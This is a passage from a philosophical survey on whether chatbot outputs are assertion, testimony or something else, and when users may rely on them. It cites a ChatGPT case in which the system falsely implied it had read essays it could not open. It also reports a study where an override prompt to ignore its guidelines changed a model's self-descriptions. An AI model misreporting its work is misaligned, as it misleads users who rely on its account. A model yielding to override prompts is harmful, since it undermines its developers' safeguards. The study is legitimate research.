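A chatbot also differs from the parrot. A listener learns what the parrot's squawk indicates by repeatedly hearing it near red things. The man with the lump may never have seen his chatbot's sentence before, so he has to understand it and rely on such answers generally being true. Once he concludes that a painless lump can be cancer, he can infer from that whatever he could have if a doctor had told him. But no speaker has to defend the claim. If his wife disputes it, Sparrow and Flenady would say that "the chatbot said so" excuses him but doesn't justify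 the claim, and that he needs reasons for thinking the chatbot reliable. A reliabilist could again count his belief as justified without such reasons.

In practice, Sparrow and Flenady ask for something close to computational reliabilism. They accept that a person with a record of sound judgement may vouch for a machine after seeing that it is reliable, even if nobody can fully explain how it works. They worry that people may hold someone responsible for outputs she could not check. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes a rule that would help her. In high-stakes areas such as health, a system could assert or deny a claim only with a certificate that auditors can check and the public can contest. Without one, it would have to return "Undetermined". People would remain responsible for vouching for what the system says.

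### The case for machine assertion

Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025) sets two conditions for asserting that a machine might one day meet: its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first condition. A model fine-tuned for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think it fails the second. Álvarez and Espinosa report the three parts of the second condition given in an earlier version of the paper: hearers keep track of the asserter's credibility, the asserter is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn believe generative AI can meet the first two parts but not the third.

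Whether an AI system can satisfy the third part depends on what "bad for it" means. If frustrating a system's goals is bad for it, an AI agent negotiating a price may already be worse off when the other side stops believing it. If only a being with feelings can be worse off, the question is much harder to answer. Butlin and Viebahn also note that people can use AI systems to make assertions on their own behalf. Löhr denies that such proxies close the gap in responsibility, because in speech one particular speaker takes on commitments to another.

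Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a far stronger claim, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that when ChatGPT is asked for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. They also argue that answering is a speech act and therefore an action, that anything that acts has intentions, and that anything with intentions has goals. They treat each step as a reasonable inference and do not claim that it holds by definition. If every step holds, chatbots meet the conditions of intention and belief.

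A common objection is that ChatGPT is just a text predictor. Cappelen and Dever point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. To the objection that ChatGPT makes things up, they answer that children do too, and nobody concludes that children have no minds.

These replies succeed against bad arguments, but they do not establish the opening observation that ChatGPT answers questions. A pocket calculator reliably gives the right result for any sum that fits its display. If that counts as answering questions, the same chain of links implies that the calculator has knowledge and intentions. If answering requires something more than reliable output, a sceptic will ask how anyone observed it in ChatGPT. Cappelen and Dever argue that people who describe ChatGPT as answering are neither speaking loosely nor pretending, but people can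 speak literally and still be wrong.

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) find weighty considerations both for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. They therefore call chatbots "proto-assertors", a category between asserting and not asserting. This suits systems that meet only some of the conditions for assertion, but users cannot work out from it how far to believe them. Classing chatbots as full assertors would not settle that either, since people assert many things that nobody should believe.

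### The dispute on LessWrong

In November 2025 a writer who posts as TsviBT published *LLM-generated text is not testimony* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. TsviBT holds that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as its words. Someone who asserts a claim stakes her reputation on it, which lets others track how often she is right and on which subjects. They can also ask her what she meant and which alternatives she rejected. If two people accuse a third of dishonesty, others can trace the accusations and may find that both came from the same source. TsviBT argues that because a language model's sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", readers can do none of this with it.

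Several commenters thought TsviBT went too far in writing that no mind behind the text carries out investigations or corrects itself. One answered that GPT-5, given a hard scientific task, writes code, corrects itself and looks up what it needs. TsviBT replied that the relevant kind of investigation produces new concepts. That is a much narrower claim, and a more capable model could refute it. Another commenter thought that models already do this kind of investigation in brief flashes when people push them hard.

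The most useful comment compares two posts. One gives a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The other collects Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, gathered in nursing homes. If both posts turned out to be written by a model, the number would be as valuable as before, because anyone can check it, but the stories would be worthless. The answer about the painless lump falls between the two. The man cannot verify it by calculation, but he can confirm it with a doctor or on a hospital's web page, and its value does not depend on anyone having lived through what it describes.

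Another commenter pointed out that much the same complaint applies to a human ghostwriter. TsviBT's essay partly agrees, since it holds that a model's text would not be the poster's testimony even if the model had a mind. Its best argument is therefore against people who publish a model's text as their own, and it applies less to someone who knowingly asks a chatbot a question. According to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions for the related reason that expert authorship is itself evidence that a text's view is worth thinking about. A model's authorship could provide the same evidence if the model had a good enough record of producing worthwhile ideas.

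### What systems output about themselves

Gerol Petruzella's *The Inconsistency Critique* argues that people are inconsistent in how they treat what chatbots tell them. In ordinary conversation they challenge a chatbot's factual claims and accept its corrections, as they would an informant's, and Petruzella argues that this commits them to assessing what it tells them on its merits. But when a chatbot says that it finds a problem interesting, they dismiss the claim because of its subject matter, without assessing it. Petruzella concludes that this looks like a convenient exemption, because taking such claims seriously could create moral obligations. He does not argue that the claims are true.

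The first part of Petruzella's argument may show less than he needs, since people challenge chatbots partly because typing "that's wrong" often produces a better answer. He replies that if the practice is only pretence, people should ask why they keep it up, but its usefulness is reason enough. Treating a chatbot's corrections as meaningful can also be a mistake. *Beyond Bullshit* argues that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because they lack the capacities that a real apology requires. Guinzburg eventually got ChatGPT to admit that it had not been able to open some of her essays, but its reply also falsely suggested that it had read the others.

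Petruzella considers the objection that the two kinds of output really do differ. Historians established the date of the Battle of Hastings by fairly reliable methods, and a model learned the date from text that depends on their work. The same text describes what humans feel, which gives the model words for feelings but no knowledge of any feelings of its own. Petruzella makes five points in reply:

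- Nobody can trace an outside chain of evidence for a person's report of pain either.
- People trust a model's factual outputs because they can check them, and indirect checks on its self-reports may be possible, for example of whether they are consistent over time.
- Anyone who raises the objection should specify what evidence would satisfy them.
- People's reports about themselves rest on access from the inside, and the lack of an outside chain does not show that a model has no such access.
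- If the difference is that humans share a biology, someone has to explain which biological features matter and whether a machine could have something equivalent.

He accepts that the difference is real and may justify treating the two kinds of output somewhat differently.

The first and fourth points count against demanding outside evidence, but the objection can rest on causes instead. A person's pain normally helps to cause her report of it, whether or not anyone else can trace how. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions on a machine's reports about itself: they must be about the machine that produces them, and they must be connected to the states they report. The claim about Hastings meets a similar causal condition, because the battle led to the records historians used. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) adds that such a history supports a model's output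 only if the corrections people made along the way survive training.

Šekrst tested the conditions on two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Sentences denying consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used for fine-tuning. Leaving out the hidden formatting that marks an assistant's turn changed the tuned models' self-descriptions more than any rewording of the question did. When Šekrst asked a tuned model to write its own diary, it described a typical human day. None of the models met both conditions. But the largest had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to current chatbots.

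These findings support Petruzella on one point. People often accept a chatbot's statement that it has no feelings but explain away a statement that it has some, and Šekrst concludes that the denials are no better as evidence, because training produced them too. The findings also give people a principled reason to believe a chatbot about the date of the Battle of Hastings while setting aside both kinds of statement about feelings. Researchers do take a model's reports of its own uncertainty seriously, because they can compare them with how often its answers are right. Petruzella finds it suspicious that people stop accepting a model's statements just where accepting them would create moral obligations, but that is also where such checks are no longer possible. He cites early research that found structures inside models that correlate with their self-reports. If further work showed that the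 reported states cause the reports, people could no longer dismiss the reports as unconnected to those states.

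## Proposals for a third category, and for treating machines as if they testified

Some philosophers think a chatbot's reply is neither an instrument reading nor testimony. Others would treat it as if it were testimony, whatever it really is. These proposals are easiest to compare using one case. A woman who takes simvastatin for her cholesterol gets a chest infection, and a doctor prescribes the antibiotic clarithromycin. She asks a chatbot whether she can take both. It replies that the antibiotic slows the breakdown of simvastatin, which can then build up and damage her muscles. This is true, but she has only the chatbot's reply to go on.

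### A category between instruments and people

Freiman argues that what talking machines produce fits neither accounts of instruments nor accounts of testimony. Accounts of instruments, he says, deal with signs such as the position of a needle and neglect the content of what the machine produces, while accounts of testimony deal with sentences but assume a human speaker. He therefore proposes a category of "technology-based beliefs", which people form from sentences with a non-human source. His point about instruments is only partly right, because a test of a device can take content into account. The researchers who graded ChatGPT's answers on testicular cancer, for example, had to understand each answer before they could mark it.

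Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier used the word "quasi-testimony" for machine outputs that resemble testimony, without developing the idea. Freiman later replaced it with "AI-testimony", which has three conditions:

- The output states a proposition or allows someone to infer one. Even a siren can do this, since drivers infer from it that there is an emergency.
- An AI generated the content and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved. This excludes a defibrillator's recorded instructions and a phone that reads out a text message from its owner's brother. It includes a virtual assistant that looks up the latest figures and reports how many vaccine doses people have received.
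- The person experiences the output much as she would experience a human's testimony. This is a matter of degree, because a talking humanoid robot is more like a person than text on a screen is.

The reply about the two drugs clearly states a proposition, and it reads like a message from a person. Whether another human was directly involved depends on where the sentence came from. If the software copied the warning word for word from a pharmacists' database, the woman has received a pharmacist's testimony through a machine, but if the model composed it, she has received AI-testimony. She has good reason to find out which it is, since a model can make up an interaction that no pharmacist described.

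If the model did compose the warning, Freiman's conditions do not help her decide whether to believe it. Under his full definition, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if the output meets the three conditions and the proposition is true. Read literally, this would give her knowledge even if the chatbot had answered at random and happened to be right. Freiman presumably wants to identify a way people can gain knowledge, but then something else has to rule out lucky guesses. The condition about experience cannot do that, because a calm, human-sounding voice doesn't make a warning more likely to be true.

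Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts that AI systems can testify and argues that a middle category of "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary. Christopher Green had already argued that a machine's output is testimony if everything on the hearer's side, including her state of mind and the abilities she uses, is the same as when a person speaks. If Green is right, the woman should judge the reply by the same rules as a pharmacist's word. Freiman would rather keep the ordinary concept of testimony for humans and add a new one for machines.

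### Taking an output at face value

Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, objects that Freiman never explains when a technology-based belief is justified. He also finds two problems with the category of instrument-based belief. The first, which he takes from Freiman, is that the category was not made for devices that produce sentences. The second comes from Freiman and Miller's argument that no instrument is reliable because none is perfectly accurate. Since Sosa requires the instrument to be reliable for the belief to be justified, their argument would mean that nobody could justifiably believe what a clock shows.

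Iizuka answers that someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 normally interprets the reading, as people always do with instruments, and believes only that it is about 1:55. The interpretation is more obvious when a man who keeps his clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and concludes that it is 1:45. Iizuka therefore replaces reliability with stability. The output must depend on the world in a constant way, and the user must have good reason to believe this and a reliable way of turning the output into a belief. A clock that is always ten minutes fast passes, but one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast does not.

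People can use speech in the same way. Iizuka imagines a man who sees all colours reversed and reports that the sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him can learn from this that the sky is blue. Iizuka therefore classifies beliefs by what the recipient does with an output, whatever its source. If she takes it at face value, as coming from a source that is trying to tell the truth, she forms a belief "by regarding as a testifier". If she works out something different from it, she forms a belief "by regarding as an instrument". His real examples come from an early version of ChatGPT, which often translated the philosophical term "defeat" with a Japanese word for losing. Users who knew this could substitute the right word.

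Suppose the woman takes the warning about her drugs at face value. Whether her belief is justified then depends on how reliable the chatbot is and how well she can recognise false replies. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. If a share *a* of the chatbot's replies are true, and the user correctly judges a share *b* of both true and false replies, the chance that a reply she believes is true is:

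ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If 60% of a chatbot's replies are true (*a*) and a user judges 90% of them correctly (*b*), she believes 54 of every 60 true replies and 4 of every 40 false ones, so 93% of the replies she believes are true. A pharmacist might judge that well. But a patient who asks because she has no idea of the answer may judge no better than chance, and with *b* at 50%, only 60% of the replies she believes are true. Iizuka accepts that only experiments can show how well people filter what chatbots tell them. The model also leaves out the harm of ignoring true replies. Even the pharmacist ignores 6 of every 60, which matters if they are warnings.

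The woman might instead regard the chatbot as an instrument. Suppose users have found that it gives a warning for 98% of the drug pairs that interact but also for 70% of those that don't. If she thought beforehand that the probability of an interaction was 0.1, the warning should raise it only to about 0.13. A reply that the drugs do not interact would have lowered it to less than 0.01. So she should check the chatbot's known quirks. Iizuka points out that these are easier to learn than a person's, because users can ask a chatbot the same question many times without being rude and can share what they find. However, a developer may change the model before users have learned its quirks.

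Iizuka's taxonomy conflates how a user takes an output with why she believes it. A user might believe the warning word for word only because a laboratory had tested the chatbot on thousands of drug pairs. Her belief falls in the testifier category because she takes the output at face value, but she relies on the chatbot's tested reliability, as she would with a thermometer.

### Make-believe

Mallory's fictionalism holds that chatbot outputs have meaning only within a game of make-believe. It draws on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object that determines what players are to imagine. A doll, for example, makes it right to imagine a baby. Mallory applies this to ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he concluded that the program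 could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks the secretary was more like someone who cries at a play. If she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night.

A game of make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory thinks people use pocket calculators this way too, imagining that they ask a question and get an answer. Similarly, the woman imagines that a well-informed character has warned her, then relies on the warning in real life.

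The game itself doesn't entitle her to do that, since people can play a similar one with a Ouija board. Mallory holds that it depends on the system, so she would have to ask how reliable its data are, how much the processing distorts them, and whether it favours true sentences over false ones. He offers no general theory of when the answers to these questions are good enough, and few patients could find those answers. He limits his account to the chatbots that existed in 2023. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue against treating the characters people talk to as mere projections of the user's mind.

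Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also concludes that chatting is make-believe, but he begins by asking what a language model is a model of. He answers that it represents a class of texts that its makers consider appropriate. He denies that it represents the world directly because many tokens are fragments of words that stand for nothing in the world, and because developers train the models on texts and call them models of language. A conversation with a chatbot is therefore an imaginary example of an appropriate text. It can become real when a person adopts it, much as an imagined bridge becomes real when engineers build it.

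Ruyant concludes that taking a chatbot's output as a claim about the world is a misuse, like navigating Brussels with a map of Lisbon. On his view, the woman has learned what a helpful adviser might plausibly tell her. To learn about her drugs, she should show the reply to a pharmacist, who can endorse the warning or reject it. Ruyant objects to services that offer an "AI doctor" because they hide the fiction. He thinks an openly fictional human doctor would be better, even if some patients felt insulted and refused to use the service.

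Ruyant's argument may be out of date by his own standard. He holds that what a model represents depends on norms of appropriate use, which can come from its makers, from institutions or from established practice. Developers now test their models for factual accuracy and reward correct answers in training, and Kikuchi and colleagues found that many people ask chatbots about their symptoms. Learning about the world may therefore have become a normal use of these models. Ruyant can reply that companies encourage misuse and that widespread misuse is still misuse, but then he has to explain which practices set the norms. Models' reliance on texts does not settle the matter either, since a map drawn entirely from travellers' reports would still be a map of the country.

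Fictionalism explains how a sensible person can talk to a chatbot, but playing along with the fiction may make her less careful. Neuroscience News reports on a University of Exeter study that attributes the popularity of chatbots to their role as fictional characters. It warns that people who see them as friendly and harmless may accept unverified news or bad advice. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that fictionalism offers insights but does not resolve ethical concerns.

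### Modelling a machine as a testifier

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that current AI systems have no intentions and so cannot literally testify. He nevertheless recommends reasoning about them as if they were human testifiers, unless they obviously differ in a way that matters to the question. He bases this on Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science, which he adapts slightly. An inference from a human testifier to a machine is good if it meets three conditions:

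1. The human and the machine have similar observable features.
2. In the human case, those features cause or ground the property of interest, such as being a source that people should rely on.
3. No known difference would break that connection in the machine.

Bell lists many similarities. The table gives five of them, with the check that each suggests in the woman's case.

| Human expert | AI system | What the woman could check |
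|---|---|---|
| Competence in a field | Reliability of outputs in that field | Tests of the chatbot on drug interactions |
| Track record | Track record | How its earlier answers turned out |
| Bias or interests | Wrongly excluded training data | Whether its training data left out some kinds of patients or drugs |
| Ignorance | Gaps in training data | Whether either drug is too new for it |
| Expert assertion | Output marked as high confidence | Whether the reply is marked as uncertain |

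He also lists features that only people have (beliefs, sincerity, and suffering the consequences of their mistakes) and features that only AI systems have (training data, post-training, and being hackable). These differences show which inferences to avoid. The woman could reason that a pharmacist had no motive to lie to her, but this would be a poor reason to believe a chatbot, because Bell lists sincerity as a feature that only people have.

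When a simple comparison fails, Bell suggests changing the imagined human. To study a medical chatbot with a flat manner, one could imagine a nurse who lacks normal emotional responses. Since chatbots tend to be agreeable, the woman could imagine a pharmacist who is anxious to please. She could then avoid hinting at the answer she hopes for.

Treating machines as if they were people is risky. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* advises against reading model-generated text that someone else shares as though a person had written it. Bell replies that his method does not attribute a mind to the machine, and he thinks its benefits are worth the remaining risk of treating a problem about AI too much like one about people.

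That risk is greater than Bell suggests. He holds that people can choose between two AI systems much as they choose between two experts, by looking at consensus, track records and bias. He adds that the differences on his list do not seem to matter here. But training data is on that list, and two chatbots that learned from the same web pages may agree because they repeat the same error. The woman could allow for this by imagining two pharmacists who studied the same faulty handbook, but she would think to do so only if she already knew how developers train chatbots.

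### What new categories are good for

In practice, Iizuka, Mallory and Bell would often give the woman similar advice. If the chatbot warns about almost everything, Iizuka would tell her to correct for this quirk, and Bell would tell her to imagine an overcautious pharmacist. Either way, she would give the warning less weight. Mallory puts more emphasis on how the system works, which the woman is less able to investigate.

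Ruyant and Bell can give conflicting advice. Suppose independent tests showed that the chatbot was right about 99% of common drug pairs, including pairs like hers. Bell's method would let her believe the warning as she would believe a pharmacist with that record. Ruyant would still call this a misuse. Unlike the others, Freiman thinks it matters whether a human wrote the sentence, but he says little about what she should believe once she knows.

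This is the basis of Bell's main objection to new categories, that they do little to answer practical questions. Learning that two chatbots both produce AI-testimony doesn't help someone decide which to trust. He adds that new definitions can mislead. Suppose a student generates several essays and hands one in, and her professor realises that a model wrote it but still learns something from it. Because the student chose the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony, although it seems an obvious case to study. Bell also criticises Rico Hauswald's redefinition of an epistemic authority as, roughly, anything that indicates the truth strongly enough for people to believe it. Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age.

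The charge is fair against Freiman, whose conditions for AI-testimony do not separate good replies from bad ones. It is less fair against Iizuka, who also introduces new categories but attaches conditions for justification to each. Freiman could also defend his treatment of the student's essay. A person who picks one of several outputs may filter out errors or may choose the wrong answer that looks most impressive, so studying selected outputs separately is reasonable.

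Defenders of a new category can also argue that old concepts provide the wrong checks. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new challenge. Bell concedes part of this, calling it a "hard" question which features a language model must have for its outputs to justify belief, because the answer depends on factors such as post-training and whether the model looks up documents. His method can help only indirectly, by clarifying what role the model is playing. But the woman with the two drugs needs to know whether the chatbot looked up its warning or made it up. Bell also accepts that new concepts may be needed later, for example to understand chatbots that reinforce a user's delusions. His disagreement with Freiman is therefore partly about timing, since he wants philosophers to find out where the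 comparison with human testifiers fails before they name a new category.

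## Whose word an AI output is: the developer's, the training texts' or the system's

The woman who asked about her two drugs might also want to know who stands behind the warning. A pharmacist who warns her composes the sentence and answers for it. With a chatbot, a company runs the system, millions of people wrote the texts it learned from, and the sentence itself may be new. Different writers treat the company, those authors or the system as the source. Four cases bring out the differences:

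- An airline's chatbot quotes a customer a fare of €180. The airline had raised the fare to €240 that morning and denies offering the lower price.
- A user gives a chatbot her grandmother's year of birth, 1931, and asks how old she was when the local railway closed. It replies that the line closed in 1965, so her grandmother was 33 or 34. No training text contains this statement.
- A chatbot fetches a hospital's web page and quotes a sentence from it.
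- A model produces a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

### The company

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, divides authorship between a machine and whoever deploys it. He was writing about programs such as route planners, which build sentences from templates and a database. Google Maps could give him directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human had considered. A thermometer's designer can predict its reading from the temperature, but no engineer had worked out step 110 of that route. Nickel therefore credits the program with the content of the directions.

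An utterance also has a force, meaning what someone does with it, such as stating a fact or making a promise. Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer to a promise, so if anyone is responsible for its speech, it must be a person or a company. He compares the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She chooses the brand, but he has to answer for the purchase. Nickel calls this proxy speech. In serious matters he wants law or convention to settle who answers for a machine, because a company might otherwise disown its system whenever that suited it. In his example, an airline's ticketing system misses a price rise and offers a fare of €180. If the law assigns the system's offers to the airline, that fare is the airline's word, although nobody there intended it. Courts have since ruled on real disputes about company chatbots.

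Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, tie proxy speech to commitments that an institution has already made. A spokeswoman can announce that the city council approves money for a bus station even if she voted against the funding, because the council has authorised her to speak for it. The institution need not have considered the particular case. A state that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from anyone who earns $50,000, and a tax collector's letter puts that commitment into words. Green and Michel argue that a sophisticated enough police robot could warn and fine drivers on its department's behalf in the same way, though in 2022 they knew of no such machine.

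The automated station announcement discussed earlier also fits this model, since the railway company decided what to tell its passengers. The €180 fare is harder to fit, because the airline had committed itself to charging €240. Green and Michel's conditions do not make the offer the airline's. But Green and Michel present these conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so a legal rule of the kind Nickel has in mind could still make the offer the airline's.

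When a general-purpose chatbot gives a user the date a local railway closed, the developer has not vouched for that date, and its staff may not know it. At most, the developer has told users that the system's answers on certain subjects are usually right. That is testimony about the system's reliability, and the user still has to infer from it that the date is correct. By contrast, a hospital that puts a chatbot on its website to give visiting hours has set those hours and authorised the system to announce them, so a visitor can take a correct reply as the hospital's word.

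If an output is treated as a company's word, the company's motives become relevant. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. He thinks the directions are insincere in a sense, even though the machine has no intentions, because someone deliberately designed it to break the norm it appears to follow. A driver who checked only that the directions got her to her destination would never notice that there was a faster route.

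### The authors of the training texts

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) argue that language models are cultural technologies, which help people pass on what they know, and that asking whether the models are intelligent agents is the wrong approach. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* with the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. They say this person is in a "technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the people who rated the model's outputs. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi add that someone with the right access to a model and its training texts can trace an output back to individual texts and their authors.

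A relationship of this kind need not be testimony. Farrell and colleagues compare large models both to Wikipedia and to markets. A Wikipedia editor writes a sentence for readers to believe, and the page's history shows who added it. A market price also summarises what many people know, but buyers and sellers don't tell anyone anything by contributing to it. Farrell and colleagues stress that models reorganise information as markets do, whereas Wikipedia merely summarises it. A model's output therefore seems more like a price, which can be good evidence even though it is nobody's testimony.

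When the members of a commission testify as a group by issuing a report, they have a procedure for agreeing on what to say. The people who wrote the training texts have no such procedure, and most of them never intended to contribute to a chatbot's answers, so it is doubtful that they testify as a group. Following the majority view on each point doesn't solve the problem, because the result can be a claim that most of them reject. Suppose three people write about a riverside path. Anna writes that it is open in winter and suitable for bicycles. Ben agrees that it is open in winter but thinks it unsuitable for bicycles, and Carla thinks it suitable for bicycles but closed in winter. A system that followed the majority on each point would reply that people can cycle there in winter, which Ben and Carla both deny.

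The quotation from the hospital's page is the best case for this view. A faithful copy gives the user the hospital's testimony, just as a warning copied from a pharmacists' database would give her a pharmacist's. Nickel similarly regards programs that translate or summarise as mere media, because they pass on other people's messages. But the copying can go wrong. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* describes searches that use an out-of-date index, return half a record, or find a passage that resembles the answer only in its wording. A model may also invent a quotation without looking anything up, in which case the quotation is not the hospital's testimony. The user can check the quotation by opening the page.

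In the railway case, only part of the reply comes from the authors. Local historians supplied the year the line closed and the user supplied the year of birth, but neither subtracted one year from the other.

### What survives training

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (August 2026) takes a position between crediting the people who wrote the training texts and dismissing them. It holds that a text-trained model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The artifacts are patterns in text left by people who observed, measured and corrected one another. A speaker has standing when she takes responsibility for what she tells someone, and a model does not acquire it by learning from such speakers.

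This inheritance can support belief only if people's corrections survive training, so it isn't enough that the training texts influenced the output. The corrections must also have brought the texts closer to the facts. A model trained on propaganda inherits a practice of revision too, but one aimed at persuading readers or pleasing the party. This condition is stricter than the one Lederman and Mahowald set for meaning in 2024. On their account, new text from a model can borrow its meaning from human text as long as its production is sensitive to whether that human text was intelligible, and propaganda is intelligible.

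An AI output can easily fail to reflect a correction. Suppose doctors recommended 20 mg of a drug until they found that this dose harmed patients with kidney disease. If 900 web pages give the old advice and 100 give the new, a model that reflects those frequencies may repeat the old dose. The developer might prevent this by removing the outdated pages or training the model further on the current guideline. If doctors discovered the harm only after training ended, the user could get the correction only from another source, such as a web search.

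*Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training preserves general patterns better than particular records. A model without search may explain a well-documented subject correctly but make up the quotations, identifiers and lists of authors that a reader would need in order to check it.

Taken literally, the condition on corrections seems too strict. A careful eyewitness may publish an accurate account that nobody needs to correct, and a model could pass it on. The account deserves belief because of what she saw. A defender of the condition can reply that the training texts also contain invented eyewitness accounts, and that without the effects of people's checking, a model is as likely to repeat one of those. On this reply, the model must retain a tendency to favour texts that would stand up to checking, and this tendency can also favour an accurate text that nobody has corrected.

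### The source of a stock reply

People can sometimes find out where an output came from by counting how often similar text appears in the training data. Šekrst's September 2026 study of small open models, discussed earlier, did this for chatbots' denials that they have a mind. Pythia and OLMo 2 were suitable because their developers have released training texts and versions of the models saved during training. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which predates the spread of chatbot transcripts. For OLMo 2, Šekrst approximated the pretraining text with a version of Dolma, a later collection that includes such transcripts.

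Šekrst gave the same forty items to 66 versions of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining and to the model after each of three later stages, and collected about 90,000 continuations. The items included sentences to complete and questions about consciousness set in different contexts. Šekrst also counted phrases in four bodies of text: the two pretraining collections, the example dialogues for fine-tuning, and the pairs of preferred and rejected answers from a later stage. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

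| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Contrary to Šekrst's expectation, OLMo 2 did not pick up the denials from web text about chatbots. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the probability of "feelings" as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have" was only 0.0013, while that of "access" was 0.96. Fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues raised the probability of "feelings" to 0.25. The pretrained model could already write as a chatbot, but 74% of the passages in which it did so came from prompts that asked it to continue a story. Fine-tuning made the chatbot's voice its default. Training on preferred answers then cut the rate at which the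 model claimed to be conscious, when asked directly, from 25% to 12%.

The standard denial therefore comes mostly from a small set of texts that people selected, which counts against treating everything a model outputs as the word of the people who wrote the web's text. The denial looks closer to the developer's word, but a developer can choose an example without asserting what it says. The people who assembled the dialogues may have taken some from another company's chatbot and may have had no view about machine minds. The reply also depends too much on the prompt to express a settled commitment. When Šekrst told the finished OLMo 2 model to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 replies.

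Phrase counts work well for a formula with distinctive wording. They would be much less useful for the closing date of a railway, which many authors may have given in different words. They also show only where the wording came from, not whether it is true, since people can train a model to repeat a true sentence as easily as a false one. Even so, the study shows that one model's outputs can have different origins, so it's a mistake to look for a single author of everything a chatbot produces.

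### The system

The case for treating the system as the source is strongest when the content is new. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, Yiu accepts that AI can transmit what people already know but calls it "not an innovator". Models have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Even if these proofs recombine techniques from the training texts, mathematicians also build on techniques they have read about, and nobody credits their new theorems to the textbooks. The developer's staff may not have known that the conjectures were true either. Farrell and colleagues themselves suggest that large models could find patterns "invisible to any particular human", and no author would have testified to such a pattern.

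The system is then the source in the sense that the content originated there. Whether it also gives its word for the theorem depends on whether machines can assert anything. Nickel's division allows a system to be the source without giving its word, since he credits a program with content but denies that the program can answer for that content. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, denies that a language model can be a contributing member of a group that understands something, because it cannot recognise that it depends on others. If DuVall is right, a model can supply mathematicians with proofs without being a contributing member of the group that understands them.

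Readers who can check a proof don't have to take anyone's word for it, and the same is true of the number that disproves the Collatz conjecture in the LessWrong example. If the proof is written in a language a computer can check, readers can rely on the checking program, provided the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about. The railway reply is partly similar, because the user can redo the subtraction herself, but she has to look up the date.

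The system includes more than the language model. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* assesses an "arrangement", which is a model with its prompt and any records, tools, checking programs or human reviewers that can affect the output. By this standard, the same model with and without web search counts as two different sources.

### Which evidence about trustworthiness matters

If the customer takes the €180 fare as the airline's word, she should ask whether the airline lets its chatbot set fares and whether it honours them. She can learn little about either from tests of the model's general knowledge. Evidence that the company gains by misleading her would be a defeater, just as learning about the coffee retailer would be for Nickel's driver. These questions matter most to someone who holds the assurance view, because neither the people who wrote the training texts nor, on most accounts,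 the system has given the customer an assurance.

When a reply passes on what other people wrote, the user needs to know how those people knew it, how recently they wrote and whether later corrections reached the model. The developer's honesty is a poor guide to this, since its staff have read very little of the training text. When the content originates in the system, the user needs to know how often the system answers similar questions correctly with its current tools. Good training texts can't replace tests of this, because a model can combine accurate statements into a false one.

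Many replies need more than one kind of evidence. Suppose the chatbot has a 90% chance of giving the right year for the railway and, independently, a 99% chance of subtracting correctly. The chance that it gets both right is about 89%. If the user confirms the year in a local history, that chance rises to 99%, whereas redoing the subtraction would raise it only to 90%. If she knows which part came from the training texts, she can tell which check is worth making.

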